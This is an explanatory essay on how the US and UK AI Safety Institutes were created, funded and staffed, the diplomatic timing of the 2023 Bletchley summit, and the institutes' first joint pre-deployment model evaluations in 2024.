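The US Department of Commerce announced the American institute in a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023). It said it would establish the institute through NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments for researchers to test models.

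NIST is not a regulator either. Companies follow most of its guidance because they find it useful or their customers expect it. Its main work on AI before the institute was the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023.

Commerce Secretary Raimondo created the institute to help carry out tasks that Executive Order 14110 had given the Commerce Department and NIST, although the Associated Press' *Biden Administration Names Director Of New AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that the order itself had established it. Because a Cabinet secretary had created the institute, a later one could change or close it without asking Congress. NIST (2023) described the institute and its consortium as central to its work under the order. Several of the tasks were due by July 2024, and these deadlines were set before the institute had a director.

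The consortium was the most distinctive part of the American design. NIST opened it to any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data, models, laboratory space or computing infrastructure. It would select members on a first-come, first-served basis from those that sent complete letters of interest, and each would normally sign a research agreement with the agency. Six of the consortium's nine tasks closely followed the executive order's technical assignments, such as benchmarks for harmful capabilities and guidance on red-teaming. The other three concerned workforce skills, how people make sense of AI, and how the companies involved at different stages of an AI system's life depend on one another. NIST sought expertise in areas including fairness, economics and psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits).

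The consortium could not start work before 4 December 2023. When it launched in February 2024, NIST (2024) counted more than 200 members, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and civil society groups. By the executive order's first anniversary, the US Department of Commerce (2024) put the number at about 280.

The drawback of this openness was that AI companies would help design the tests for their own models. Sunak had complained that they were marking their own homework. NIST argued that the technology was changing too fast for the agency to follow without the people building it. That is a reasonable argument for consulting companies, and the civil society members could push back, but companies usually have more staff to send to technical meetings.

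The institute had no budget of its own when Raimondo announced it. In March 2024 four senators, two from each party, praised the inclusion of $10 million in that year's spending bill, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by a NIST official, shows that this was not extra money. NIST would move "up to" $10 million from its existing research programme, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. NIST's total budget fell by more than 10% that year, and its backlog of building repairs had grown sharply, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Biden asked Congress for another $47.7 million for NIST's work on AI in 2025, part of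 it for the institute.

On 7 February 2024, more than three months after the announcement, Raimondo named the institute's first leaders, with Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute's director, CTO* describes Kelly as an economic policy adviser in the White House and Tabassi as an AI official at NIST. The Associated Press reported that Kelly had also helped draft the executive order. Five more people joined the leadership team in April, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

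### The two institutes compared

| | UK AISI | US AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First announced | 26 October 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Starting point | Frontier AI Taskforce, with a research team in place | NIST's existing AI specialists and its AI Risk Management Framework |
| Main emphasis | Testing models and researching safety | Standards, guidance and test environments |
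| Initial money | £100 million for the taskforce, then annual funding to the end of the decade, subject to need | None at first; up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 from NIST's existing budget |
| First leader | Ian Hogarth, chair since June 2023 | Elizabeth Kelly, director, named in February 2024 |
| Staff | Two dozen researchers in February 2024; over 30 in May | About a dozen staff in October 2024 |
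| Outside organisations | 22 partners in February 2024 | More than 200 consortium members in February 2024 |
| Computing | Priority access to a £300 million network | No dedicated supercomputer; consortium members could offer infrastructure |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |

At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was about $125 million, more than twelve times the American $10 million. The comparison is rough because the $10 million was for a single year and the £100 million was not. Still, Britain led in public funding for a safety institute, although the United States was far ahead in private investment in AI.

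The two institutes were most alike in their legal powers. The US AISI could not itself demand the reports that Executive Order 14110 required from developers, but it was part of the Department of Commerce, which could. No British department had an equivalent power.

### Testing a model and writing a standard for tests

A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into protected computers might give it a set of break-in tasks and record how often it succeeds. The result measures one model's performance under the conditions the tester chose.

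Those conditions can matter more than the model. Imagine that on each task the model succeeds in one attempt out of five. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%. Another allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the expected result is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

Both testers are honest and used the same model, but a government might relax after reading the first report and call an emergency meeting after reading the second.

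A testing standard settles such choices in advance. It can specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, what counts as success and what the tester has to disclose. Writing one doesn't require access to any particular model, and a good standard lets hundreds of companies produce comparable results. But testers still have to apply the standard to a model to find any dangers.

Sensible standards also depend on trying out methods first. Araujo and colleagues quote a July 2024 NIST plan in which the agency said that some protocols, including AI red-teaming, might need more work before anyone could standardise them. They also distinguish developing a standard (working out good practice) from setting one (turning that practice into a rule that organisations follow). In its first year, the US AISI, like NIST, mostly developed standards. The UK AISI left standard-setting to the AI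 Standards Hub, a separate body led by the Alan Turing Institute.

### Duplicates or complements

The two institutes arguably complemented each other. Britain had testers, computing and some access to models, but no jurisdiction over most of the companies. The United States had jurisdiction and an agency, NIST, whose guidance companies already used, but few people to test models. British researchers could find out which tests worked, and NIST could turn those tests into guidance for the American companies that build most frontier models. The first year's record roughly fits this account. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that only Britain had published substantial work on specific evaluations. The US AISI had published a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models and the most detailed plans for future tests.

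The founding documents support the opposite argument better than the record does. The Commerce Department mentioned evaluating the most advanced models in its first sentence about the institute, and the British department saw a role for government in "supporting greater standardisation" of evaluations. Each institute wanted to do some of the other's work. Both would also ask the same few companies for access and compete for the same few experts. Christiano, for example, reviewed the British government's paper on frontier risks in October 2023 and was working for the Americans six months later. Companies had reason to be annoyed by two sets of requests, and Araujo and colleagues point out that companies might also worry about governments sharing sensitive details of their models with one another.

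Some duplication is useful, though. According to the British founding paper, outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models. Outsiders also cannot verify a test that only one government has run, and a second team may catch its mistakes. The department also argued that only governments could test for some threats to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Washington was unlikely to rely on a foreign institute, even a British one, for those tests.

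In late 2023 the institutes' work was mostly complementary, more because of their different resources than any agreed division of labour. The best evidence is the March 2024 statement in which the senators said that NIST would spend the first $10 million partly on experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, the kind of people Britain had been hiring since the summer. The US AISI concentrated on standards because NIST already knew how to write them, and it moved towards testing as soon as it had money.

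### The claim to be first

On 1 November, neither country had a body called an AI safety institute. Britain had announced one six days earlier and already had a working taskforce with researchers, a chair, an advisory board and a budget. The taskforce lacked only the new name and permanent status, which it received on 2 November. The United States had said only that it would create an institute. It had NIST, whose specialists had published a framework for AI risk before the British taskforce existed, but the new institute had no director, funding or consortium members.

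It is unclear when the US AISI came into existence. In February 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* still said that it "will be established" at NIST, while the Associated Press called it newly established on the same day. By April the department was referring to its establishment in the past tense. Digital Policy Alert, an independent tracker of technology rules, listed the American institute at the time as announced, in its 1 November 2023 entry *Announced establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI)*, and the British one as founded, in its entry for the next day, *Established AI Safety Institute*.

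So Sunak's claim holds, whether one counts from the announcement or the launch. But the achievement is smaller than it sounds, because the institute was largely the taskforce under another name. The founding paper described the taskforce as "the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI", so the institute was first only as a continuation of it.

British ministers were also more careful with their wording in formal documents than in speeches. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) called the institute "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest". The phrase "focused on advanced AI safety" weakens NIST's otherwise good claim to have started earlier, since NIST's framework of January 2023 covered AI of every kind.

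The Americans didn't dispute any of this. Their founding documents contain no claim that the US AISI was first. The headline of the Commerce Department's release promised an institute "to Lead Efforts on AI Safety", which could be read as a challenge to London, but the opening sentence refers only to the US government's own efforts. The Americans did claim a first in February 2024, but for the consortium, which NIST announced as the "first-ever consortium dedicated to AI safety". Still, the November announcement meant that Sunak had only six days as the sole leader with an AI safety institute to talk about, and journalists had two institutes to write about by the time he launched Britain's.

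### What other governments copied

Within a year, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or something like one. Araujo and colleagues compared them using public documents and grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to their work or plans, which also included research, standards and cooperation with others.

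The study credits Britain with the idea, tracing the model to the taskforce of April 2023 and describing all three institutes as heavily influenced by the process that led to Bletchley. That would make the American institute partly British in origin. But the study also states that it did not set out to explain why the institutes emerged, so its account of their origins is an untested judgement.

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 and borrowed from both countries. It took the name and general form that had emerged at Bletchley. Unlike the British institute, which did its own research, the Japanese one announced that it would do no research and development and planned to use evaluations developed elsewhere. Japan followed the United States on substance, aligning its AI guidelines for business with NIST's framework and publishing a document that showed how the two correspond.

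Other governments copied less. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. Canada promised C$50 million for an institute but had published little about it by the autumn of 2024. France combined evaluation with a strong emphasis on innovation. Araujo and colleagues doubted that the EU or Canada had the staff, money and access to companies to work at the forefront of evaluation, except in partnership with Britain and the United States. Others admired the British model of a well-funded state team testing frontier models, but it was expensive and few could reproduce it. An institute that adapted tests and guidance from elsewhere was much cheaper. GZERO Media's *National safety institutes — assemble!* reports that governments formed an international network of the institutes in Seoul in May 2024, which made this borrowing easier.

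Araujo and colleagues regard the lack of regulatory powers as mostly an advantage because it kept the institutes small, let them concentrate on technical work and spared them political fights. They suggest that companies still had a reason to cooperate, since refusing a voluntary request might lead to a compulsory one. That threat depends on a government's willingness to legislate, and Sunak had just told the companies that he was in no hurry. The study also records criticisms that the institutes neglect fairness or competitiveness, repeat the work of existing standards bodies, and are too close to the industry they examine.

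The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024 with €46.5 million in setup funding, has an AI safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models, much as the British and American institutes set out to do. Unlike them, it also enforces the EU's AI Act, so it was the only one of the seven bodies whose requests were backed by law.

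## How the two governments handled the summit week

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the Monday of the summit week. On the Wednesday, as the summit opened, Harris gave her speech in London and the United States announced its own safety institute. Observers disagreed about whether the Biden administration was trying to draw attention away from Sunak, had agreed the timetable with the British government, or was thinking mainly about American politics. Most of the evidence is testimony, much of it anonymous and given during the summit, so it matters who each witness was and what they stood to gain.

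### The complaints

Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, made the best-known accusation. "The US definitely cut across the summit," he told Bloomberg, and he called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. Menon spoke for neither government, so he was more disinterested than most of the witnesses, but he was also judging as an outsider. His word "insensitive" fits carelessness at least as well as a plan.

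Shortly before Harris spoke, MacAskill of Reuters wrote that some in the governing Conservative Party had questioned the timing and suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow the summit. A fuller Reuters report by MacAskill and Coulter (2023), *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'*, attributed the suspicion to British executives and lawmakers. Reuters did not name the politicians or say how many there were. Conservatives wanted their leader to have the week's headlines to himself, and backbench MPs would not normally have seen what officials in the two capitals were telling each other.

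Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt opened their Politico story with the line "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss." The Tech Oversight Project, an American campaign group, republished the article in *FLASHBACK* (2024) in July 2024, as Harris gathered support for her presidential run. At least some of her admirers evidently thought that upstaging Sunak reflected well on her.

Harris's aides told Politico in the same article that one of her goals was to tell other countries, including the UK, that the American approach should be their blueprint. This agrees with the background note her office sent to reporters that day. The White House had also announced on 26 October that her trip would advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI and include a "major policy speech" in London on 1 November.

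At Bletchley Park on 2 November, Harris praised both Sunak and her own government. According to the White House transcript, she said that Sunak had shown "great leadership in bringing us all together". She then said, "potentially immodestly", that the United States had taken bold action that could instruct other nations. She also used strong language for a guest, saying that part of the American role in the meetings had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks.

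The remarks by Vice President Harris and her aides are good evidence that the Americans wanted other countries to follow their lead, but weaker evidence that anyone picked the dates to hurt Sunak. A government can want to be the model for others and still want its ally's summit to go well.

### The embassy event

The most concrete complaint was about guests. MacAskill and Coulter, citing two sources, reported that Harris had invited several research groups to a closed-door event at the US Embassy on the Wednesday, which meant some of them might have to leave Bletchley Park early. The embassy is about 50 miles from Bletchley, so anyone who went to London for the early afternoon would probably have missed the rest of the day's discussions.

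Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of the London AI company Builder.ai, told Reuters that this was "a huge issue" and undermined "the core focus here". A source in Britain's technology department, which had organised the summit, was less critical, telling MacAskill and Coulter that it was not necessarily bad that the Americans had announced a "policy blitz" to coincide with the summit, but "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

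That last remark is minor, but it is the best sign of real British irritation because the person who made it was otherwise trying to play the whole thing down. It is also evidence that the two governments had not planned every detail of the week together, since they invited the same people to two places on the same afternoon.

The scale of the problem is less clear, since Reuters did not report how many guests left. About 250 people heard Harris's speech, while the summit had room for about 100 participants, so most of her audience cannot have come from Bletchley Park. Many civil society groups in town that week had not been invited to the summit, so Sunak lost no guests when they went to hear her.

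The private event is also hard to confirm. Bilbassy-Charters, the reporter travelling with Harris, recorded that the vice president finished speaking at 1:59 pm and would next greet embassy staff without the press. By 3:24 pm the reporter had written that they were back at the hotel. Harris could have met researchers in between, but the log contains no record of it.

Harris's absence from Bletchley Park on the first day was probably not a snub. Raimondo represented the United States that day, and the session for national leaders was on Thursday, when Sunak also arrived, according to Bloomberg. Biden's decision to stay home was not unusual. The Independent reported that the French, German and Canadian leaders were not expected either, and in June the United States had promised in writing only to attend at a high level. The timing and location of her speech, though, are still open to criticism.

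### How much notice Britain had

A British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had disclosed their plan for an institute "months ago" and that the announcement was planned to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with the UK on both the summit and the policy announcements.

A week later, the civil servant Emran Mian gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a less impressive version under his own name. He said the United States had "confirmed shortly before the summit" that it was going to create an institute, but he still referred to it as something the Americans "may create".

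Both accounts can be true. American officials might have mentioned the idea in the summer and committed to it in October. Mian's word "confirmed" suggests that he had heard of it before. But in that case, "told months ago" makes a tentative conversation sound like a firm plan, and British officials would have had much less time to prepare for the announcement than that phrase implies.

Matt Clifford told the same committee that he and his colleagues had been in contact with the White House and the Commerce Department weekly at first and then daily, which makes a complete surprise hard to believe. Clifford was two days from leaving his post, so he had little career reason to flatter Washington, although his own reputation was partly tied to the summit's. Mian said they had also had good conversations with American officials about the executive order. Neither man told the MPs whether the Americans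 had consulted Britain on the date of the order or only told it the date.

The date of Biden's order was publicly known by the end of October. Paul Rennie, who led the global economy group at the British Embassy in Washington, recorded a podcast with the Washington AI Network (2023) on the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech. The host said in her introduction that the order was coming on 30 October. Rennie called the planned British institute "a global first" and did not mention an American one. He may not have known of it, or he may have left the announcement to the Americans, as a diplomat normally would.

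Early notice can help allies compete as well as coordinate, though the officials who cited it did not say so. If the British government knew that the Americans would announce an institute during the summit, it also knew that Sunak had to announce Britain's before then to claim the world's first. He did so on 26 October, six days before the American announcement. There is no evidence that he chose the date for this reason, and a prime minister would naturally make a big speech just before his own summit.

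British ministers noticed the comparison. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, recalled Donelan saying that the Americans planned an institute but Britain could "do it a lot quicker" because it already had an organisation.

### Why neither side would admit to a quarrel

Asked on a Politico podcast whether Washington had stolen his thunder with the executive order, Sunak replied, "I think actually the opposite," and said he was "really pleased" the United States had taken this moment to act. At his closing press conference, he called the American institute "a very welcome development" and said that close work between the two countries "was what we wanted to achieve at this summit". He skilfully presented a competing announcement as one of the summit's results. A Downing Street source took a similar line on Harris's speech, telling The Independent, "It's all part of it."

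Sunak had little room to complain publicly about the United States. Nover, in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, quotes Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, on the prime minister's "truly dire polling numbers" and his need for a success to show voters at home. If he had complained, those voters would have concluded that he had lost. The Institute for Government, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, doubted that many voters would notice the summit and suspected that he was thinking about his legacy, but a public row would not have helped his legacy either.

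Britain also needed the United States, because its testers wanted access to American models and a partner in Washington. On the evening of the speech, Sunak welcomed Harris to Downing Street for talks on Israel, Gaza and Ukraine, followed by dinner with their spouses. AI was one part of a much larger relationship, and few prime ministers would have disrupted that meeting over the timing of a speech.

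The Americans had their own reasons to avoid a public dispute. Harris had come to persuade other countries to adopt her government's approach, and a dispute with one of its closest allies would have made that harder. China's vice minister of science and technology was also at the summit, and neither ally would have wanted to argue in front of him.

Both governments would have denied a quarrel whether or not there was one, so their denials are almost worthless as evidence. Remarks that went against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, such as the department source's wish that guests would stay and Mian's "shortly before the summit". Reports of a quarrel also deserve scepticism, since a story about two allies falling out is easier to sell than one about officials exchanging schedules.

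### "We will compete as nations"

Bloomberg reported that Raimondo said at the summit that countries must work together on global problems but that "we will compete as nations". The remark has often seemed like an open admission of rivalry. In an article about American reluctance to let Britain lead, the words read like a warning to Sunak.

Raimondo's prepared text, however, suggests that she meant competition among nations in general. She planned to say that countries could and should look for shared answers to worldwide problems "even as nations compete vigorously". The line comes between a reference to cooperation "across the globe", beyond the United States and Britain, and a reminder that the superpowers had worked together in the nuclear age. If she had one rival in mind, it was far more likely China than Britain, whose institute she had just promised to work with.

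She seems to have changed the wording as she spoke. "We" is more pointed than "nations", and some people in the room could have taken it to mean the United States, but it could just as easily have meant all 28 countries present. Clifford, who had strong reasons to interpret the remark favourably, told MPs that she had given "a full-throated endorsement" of British leadership and of close collaboration. The quotation is very weak evidence of rivalry.

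### An order finished in time for a trip

American politics may explain the timing of Biden's executive order on AI better than friendship or rivalry with Britain. Biden faced an election in a year, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and an executive order was the most he could do alone. Most of the order dealt with American workers, tenants, patients and federal offices.

Harris's aides told Politico that she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on foreign trips. Several officials said she had pressed the administration to have announcements and a finished order ready for her to discuss that week. One paraphrased her as saying in June, after the administration had announced an order, that she wanted to see a timeline for getting it done "as fast as possible".

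The official's chronology is doubtful. The White House first publicly mentioned an order in July, and Britain did not set the summit for November until 24 August. In June, Harris could have been thinking of an autumn summit but not of 1 November. The story also flatters the vice president by crediting her with speeding up a slow bureaucracy. Even so, more than one official described the pressure, and governments, like other large organisations, often finish work because somebody important has to announce it.

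If the aides were right, the summit served as a deadline for the White House. Sunak could then have claimed some credit for the order, even though it drew attention away from him, and he came close to doing so in his reply to Politico.

Morten Løkkegaard, a Danish politician from the European Parliament, was in Washington that week. He told Axios (2023) that every government naturally wanted to show "their own audience" that it had the matter in hand. He said it was no coincidence that so many governments were presenting their measures at once, and he thought it a good thing. Løkkegaard had no special knowledge of the White House's schedule, but he was a politician himself, and the G7 had issued its code of conduct on the same day as Biden's order, which fits his account.

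Domestic politics accounts for why Biden wanted an executive order and why Harris wanted to announce something, but it does less to explain why she gave a speech in London on the summit's first day asking other countries to follow the American example.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington meant to upstage Sunak | Little notice, announcements placed to take attention from the summit, and lukewarm support for British plans | The speech and private event on the opening day; aides' talk of a blueprint for every country | British notice of the plans; American support for the Declaration and the testing statement |
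| The two governments planned the week together | Early notice, dates that suited both, and statements prepared in advance | Daily contact before the summit; Raimondo's partnership pledge | The clash over guests; late confirmation of the American institute |
| American politics set the calendar | Work that began before the summit, content aimed at Americans, and dates that served American politicians | The order's long drafting and domestic content; Harris's demand for something to announce | The choice of London for the speech |

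These explanations can overlap. The White House might have hurried the order along for its own purposes even if officials told London about it, and Harris's staff might have enjoyed the result. Bloomberg reported that her staff were pleased with the attention her speech received.

If Sunak had scheduled the summit for December, a White House determined to overshadow him would have held the executive order until then, while one concerned only with American politics would have signed it when it was ready. The aides' account falls between these, because Harris wanted the order finished in time for her trip but nobody described holding it back. The evidence best supports the view that the Americans used the summit as a deadline and a platform for their own policy, gave the British enough warning to avoid a shock, and did not worry much about the effect on their host.

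### What the timing cost Sunak

Biden's order overshadowed Sunak's summit only in part. Scott Nover wrote in GZERO Media that the order had drawn some attention away from Sunak because it gave people more to study than the Bletchley Declaration did. Dev Saxena of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Nover that Downing Street deserved credit for "a great event" but that the White House had produced the most detailed set of AI policies that any American administration had issued.

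The press still paid attention to the summit. Harris's office sent out a collection of coverage of her speech while she was still meeting Sunak. According to the American Presidency Project's *ICYMI*, the first headline, from the Associated Press, mentioned the British summit before turning to her. Politico opened with a joke but called the first day "quietly successful" and described the declaration signed by China, the United States and the EU as a diplomatic coup.

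Sunak's position weakened further in Parliament. When the committee questioned Mian on 8 November, Clark read him passages from the draft American rules on federal agencies' use of AI, including risky uses in policing, immigration and housing. Clark also pointed out that Harris expected the American institute to give technical guidance to regulators. Mian said it was slightly too early to say whether the British institute would do the same. Clark told him, "We are already behind," and Mian replied that "on safety, we are moving very quickly".

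Clark was a Conservative, and his committee had been asking for a small AI bill before Biden signed his executive order. The order gave him a stronger, more specific argument. This was a kind of American influence, since British MPs began to judge their own government against American measures. Washington did not have to intend it, and holding the summit in a quieter week would only have delayed it.

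### The partnership pledge

In the prepared text of the speech announcing the American institute, Raimondo also committed to "establishing a formal partnership" with the British one. Harris told reporters the next day that she and Sunak had discussed this collaboration and that it would be part of the follow-up to the summit.

The United States had pledged only to make an agreement later, but some people thought it had already made one. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) listed "agreements" between the British institute and both the US AISI and the government of Singapore. A week after the summit, Mian said only that officials were "already picking up the conversation" about what the collaboration would look like. Nobody had announced which institute would test which models, or whether they would share results.

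Politico questioned how much the Americans would need or trust a British partner once their own institute was running, since most leading AI companies were American and Washington was nervous about national security. The companies complained in private that institutes all over the world might soon ask to look inside their models.

The pledge is still better evidence of coordination than the compliments. Raimondo made it publicly at Sunak's summit, when she could have presented the American institute as a replacement for the British one. She also supplied a supportive statement for the British announcement the next day. Press offices often exchange such statements, but they have to share drafts with each other to do so.

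### The testing statement of 2 November

On the summit's second day, Sunak chaired a smaller session on testing. The result was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of what the participants had agreed. They were:

- Governments: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union.
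- Companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

Seven of the nine companies were the ones that had made the first voluntary commitments at the White House in July. Clifford said the organisers called them "the White House seven". Britain built its guest list by adding Mistral, a French start-up that favoured open models, and Elon Musk's xAI. Its list of safety policies in October had started from an American list in much the same way.

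The participants agreed that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations took place, above all for risks to national security and public safety, but also for significant harms to society. They planned to invest in their own testers, exchange staff, and develop shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

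Governments accepted this role for frontier models "developed within their countries", in accordance with their own laws. For most of the companies present, that country was the United States. Countries where people only used the models kept the right to protect their citizens, and could expect to receive test results where it was safe and appropriate to share them. Britain was in that position for nearly every frontier model except those Google DeepMind developed in London.

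The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* announced "a new global hub based in the UK" with the backing of leading countries and companies. The testing statement was more modest, presenting the UK AISI as Britain's contribution to the work without making it a global hub. Some of the supporting quotations in the press release were also less enthusiastic than its headline. The German government was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute, and the French drew attention to their own programmes.

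Sunak called the result a "historic agreement". Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on tests before releasing their next models. The written statement used weaker language, saying that participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and that governments would "plan to" do most of the rest. It set no deadline for handing over a model and no minimum testing period, and it did not specify any test result that would delay a release.

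Clifford also said Britain wanted governments to be able to test a model at least in the form the public would get. They would use a chatbot if the company sold the model that way, train it further if customers could, and have the full model if the company meant to release it. Britain was not asking for the weights at this stage. It had arranged for companies not to record its testers' questions, so that they could not be used to train a later model. These terms were sensible but less demanding than the British government's own advice of 27 October, which had suggested also giving outside evaluators a version without its safety features.

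China took part in the summit but not in this agreement. When MPs asked whether it had refused, Clifford said that it had not, because Britain had always meant to keep the session for like-minded countries. He argued that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so intrusive security tests were a matter for governments that already trusted each other. He later told ChinaTalk, in *Matt Clifford*, that Bletchley had a "thin" global layer and another among Western countries that was "quite thick and getting thicker".

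"Thick" overstates the arrangement, which had no legal force. Clifford conceded to MPs that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. Britain depended more on that good faith than the United States did, because Biden had ordered his Commerce Secretary three days before the arrangement to make developers report their safety tests to the federal government, and Sunak had no comparable requirement to rely on.

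## What the two institutes did together after the summit

At Bletchley Park, Raimondo promised a formal partnership between the American and British institutes. Five months later, on 1 April 2024, she and Donelan signed the agreement in Washington. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called the signing "the culmination of that commitment".

### The memorandum of April 2024

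The agreement was a memorandum of understanding, a document in which governments record what they intend to do without binding themselves in law. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the text, the institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
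- work together on technical research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

The two governments also planned similar partnerships with other countries and joint work on international testing standards.

These terms were easy to meet because a joint test of a public model usually requires no special access from the company that made it, and the governments could "explore" staff exchanges without arranging any. The exception for contracts mattered more because a company could give a model to one institute on condition that it not share the results with the other.

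Donelan told TIME that the agreement let the Americans "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute, because Britain's was "up and running". When the interviewer contrasted Britain's £100 million with the American $10 million, she defended Washington, saying it could also draw on experts elsewhere in government. She claimed seniority for Britain while offering help, which fairly describes the relationship that spring. A fortnight later she told MPs that her institute was carrying out the world's first government evaluations of advanced AI, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

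Raimondo also described the agreement in American terms. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, she said it would speed up both institutes' work "across the full spectrum of risks", a phrase Harris had used in London.

### Access to models in 2024

The partnership depended on companies handing over models, and MPs soon doubted that they were. In April 2024, Greg Clark asked Donelan whether the institute had received the new models developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". She replied that the institute was the first in the world to test models before and after deployment, but would not go into specifics, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), a copy of the official record.

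In its last report before the July election, Clark's committee raised concern at suggestions that some developers had refused access, and urged the next government to name them. In its announcement, carried by Wired-Gov as *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee described such refusals as a contravention of the Bletchley agreement. That is too strong, since the statement of 2 November did not oblige companies to submit any particular model.

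At least one company did cooperate. In June 2024, Anthropic disclosed that the UK AISI had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US AISI, within three months of the two institutes signing their memorandum. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that quotes the disclosure, suggests that the UK AISI had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a guess, but the concern is sound, because a tester who cannot get past a model's refusals may miss what a determined user will find later.

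On 29 August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AISI its own access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner when suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the arrangement in more competitive terms. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* quotes him as saying that testing should happen "at the national level" and that the "US needs to continue to lead!" British officials probably did not welcome that, since OpenAI was one of the three companies that Sunak had said, 14 months earlier, would give Britain early access to their models.

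### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. In both cases they gave the company their findings before the release and published them some weeks afterwards.

The institutes used much the same method each time. According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran trial versions of the tests and read through the results for faults that might have held the model back. They corrected the prompts and software, then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it could run commands and use software tools over a series of steps until it finished the task or ran out of time.

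The institutes mostly worked in parallel rather than jointly. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks. The US institute relied mostly on public benchmarks, while the UK institute used many tasks it had developed privately. Private tasks avoid the risk that a model has seen the answers in training, but outsiders can't repeat or check the tests as they can with public benchmarks.

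The table gives the main scores, with the best result among the older models that the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
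| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The o1 model has two entries because two official documents give different figures. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 36%, while the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives 46%. The model would be well behind the best older model at 36% and level with it at 46%.

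Many of the gaps are too small to mean much. On the American cybersecurity test, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 tasks and the best older model solved 14. For a success rate of 35% on 40 tasks, the standard error, a usual measure of how far chance could move the result, is roughly

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The result for o1 is more informative, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. It scored 45% when a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked, and 35% when averaged over single attempts.

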